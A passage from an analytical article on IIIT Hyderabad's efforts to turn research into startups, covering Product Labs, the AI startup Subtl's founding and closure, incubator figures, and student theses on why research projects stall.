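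IIIT Hyderabad traces the company to a corridor conversation between Shrivastava, Loganathan and Prakash Yalla, the head of Product Labs. Yalla, Loganathan's former classmate and college roommate, had set up research laboratories at Honeywell and came to the institute at Loganathan's suggestion. According to IIIT Hyderabad's *Tech Translation Tales*, Product Labs assigned an intern, Vishnu Ramesh, to build a proof of concept. He decided to turn it into a company, with Shrivastava as co-founder.

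Product Labs normally looks for an outside company or entrepreneur to take a technology further, so Subtl found its founder partly by luck. Subtl also worked differently from co-innovation. Companies brought their problems to the institute, which passed them on to Subtl, but Subtl's own team built the product. Its early customers included a large shipping and manufacturing company, banks and an organisation that buys defence equipment.

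Shrivastava said that without Product Labs there would have been no product and no company. Yalla thought that an entrepreneur approaching a public-sector bank alone would not have won the contract, and that the institute's name made the sale quicker. *Lab to Land* hardly discusses reputation, but in this case it may have mattered as much as the prototype. Yalla also complained that customers expected too much of AI. They often asked whether Subtl could talk like Amazon's Alexa, which the company was not ready to attempt given the variety of Indian accents.

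The institute's account dates from the pandemic lockdown, when revenue covered Subtl's running costs and the founders were preparing to raise money. Telangana Today (2023) reported that Subtl had raised $100,000 from two investors. In April 2024 Ramesh was seeking another $1 million, and in July 2025 he announced that Subtl was closing. Inc42's *GenAI Startup subtl.ai Shuts Shop After Failing To Raise Funds* put its total funding at $200,000 and its revenue since 2020 at 5.5 million rupees, or roughly $60,000.

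He blamed the closure on the failure to raise that money and on a lack of market focus, among other things. The second reason casts doubt on the institute's earlier account, which had presented the technology's usefulness for almost any kind of document as a strength. Subtl had a prototype, a founder and customers, so it had overcome the obstacles that Loganathan described, but it still could not sell enough. *Lab to Land* covers that later stage in much less depth. Many startups fail, and one closure cannot settle whether the approach works, but it is a reason for caution about the institute's accounts of its newer companies, which also come from their early days.

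### What Product Labs and the incubator have produced

In an undated profile, IIIT Hyderabad credits Product Labs with seven or eight startups in a single year. According to the profile, the group had up to 120 projects under consideration and was actively helping 15 to 20 of them at a time. The 120 projects are mostly ideas that the group might pursue. The startups are a more useful measure, but the institute does not report how many survived, what they earned or how many licences it sold.

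The technologies mentioned in IIIT Hyderabad's profile of Yalla include a video editor that matches a speaker's lip movements to new speech, a device that measures pressure under the foot and an attachment that lets old water meters send their readings to a screen. Product Labs also worked on Matchday AI, which analyses badminton matches. That project began when the broadcaster Star Sports asked the institute for help with another sport, and a research team adapted the technology for the Premier Badminton League. Yalla says that badminton academies now use it. The project is closer to the process Loganathan describes, in which a company brings a problem to the institute, although the institute's researchers did the work of adapting the technology.

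Product Labs is much smaller than the Centre for Innovation and Entrepreneurship, which opened in 2008 and also supports startups from outside the institute. The centre relaunched in about 2017 to focus on deep tech, meaning products that depend on new scientific or engineering research. By then, other organisations in Hyderabad could help ordinary startups. India Education Diary's *IIITH launched its deeptech startup initiative, CIE v2.0* reports that the centre "enabled" over 300 startups and incubated 250 in its first nine years. The 300 probably include companies that received some help without joining the incubator. Together the startups had raised about 350 million rupees, an average of only 1.4 million for each of the 250.

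CIE-IIITH reports more recent totals of 150 million rupees invested in startups, more than 2,000 jobs and just over 40 engagements between startups and researchers. The number of engagements is the most relevant to research translation. Even if each one involved a different company, they would cover only about one in six of the 250 startups from the centre's first nine years, and the centre has admitted many more since. The comparison is a little unfair to Loganathan, because most of those early startups joined before the centre made research its main purpose. Still, it suggests that the number of startups at CIE is a poor guide to how much research reaches the market.

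### Studies by Loganathan's students

Loganathan promised a follow-up analysis for 2018 that would have helped answer this question, but the institute does not mention one in its later accounts of Product Labs. The nearest equivalents are studies by students he supervised.

Nair, Loganathan and Rangaswamy presented *Discovering the Journey to Success of Research Productised Startups*, a paper on companies built from research, at a conference in Nagpur in December 2023. Some catalogues list the paper under 2022. Loganathan also advised Srinath Nair's thesis on the same subject, *Bridging Theory and Practice* (June 2024). For the thesis, Nair interviewed founders of such startups, particularly ones that IIIT Hyderabad had supported, and surveyed experienced people in Hyderabad's startup community. He concluded that success depended on the university, the technology transfer office, early testing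 of the market and the founders' backgrounds.

The abstract gives no sample sizes and does not rank these factors. Founders can explain how the technology transfer office helped them, but the study cannot show whether that help was decisive without a comparison with similar startups that did not receive it. Nair also drew on his own involvement in the same startup community and on advice from Loganathan, who had helped create the office, so he was well placed to get candid interviews but not to judge the institute as an outsider.

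According to IIIT Hyderabad's July 2025 summary *Swaraj Singh Chauhan*, a second thesis examined the stages at which research projects stall. Chauhan surveyed more than 50 master's and doctoral researchers at leading Indian institutes and interviewed researchers, professors and technology transfer officers. The researchers had little contact with industry and little training in how to think about products. Universities rewarded them for novelty, and corporate jobs paid better than staying to develop their work. Chauhan added that computer science research can quickly lose its value if testing is delayed.

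These findings partly correct *Lab to Land*, where Loganathan attributed the shortage of academic founders mainly to researchers enjoying research more than products. Responses to Chauhan's survey suggest that some researchers might be willing to start companies if they knew more about the market or were able to take the risk. Bringing in an entrepreneur is sensible if researchers simply prefer research, but if money and promotion rules hold them back, the university could also change how it pays and assesses them, which *Lab to Land* does not propose. However, the survey recorded what researchers believe holds them back, and people may find it easier to blame pay or promotion rules than their own lack of interest.

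### Dean, and the incubator in 2025–26

In November 2025 the institute made Loganathan Dean of Resource Development, Alumni Affairs and Industry Relations. IIIT Hyderabad's *Prof. Ramesh Loganathan* (2025) gives his term as two years, which the institute can extend by one year and then by three more. He is responsible for building up the institute's funds, creating a formal alumni association and strengthening the institute's work with government and the software and semiconductor industries. The industry relations role continues his earlier work, but fundraising and alumni work make the job considerably broader than research translation.

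The incubator's main programme for young companies, Avishkar, became smaller over the same period. CIE-IIITH chose seven startups from more than 193 applications for the summer of 2025 and offered each up to 4 million rupees. For the summer of 2026 it chose five from more than 110 and offered up to 1 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIIT-Hyd* (2026). The centre had renamed the programme from accelerator to venture studio, so the smaller sums may reflect a new design rather than a shortage of money. It promised both groups help from the institute's researchers.

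At a demo day for its winter 2025 startups, the centre presented companies developing medical diagnostics, autonomous systems and new materials from work in the institute's laboratories. Deccan Chronicle's *CIE-IIIT Hyderabad Hosts Winter 2025 Demo Day* reported that several investment funds attended. The companies were at roughly the stage when Subtl began seeking serious investment.
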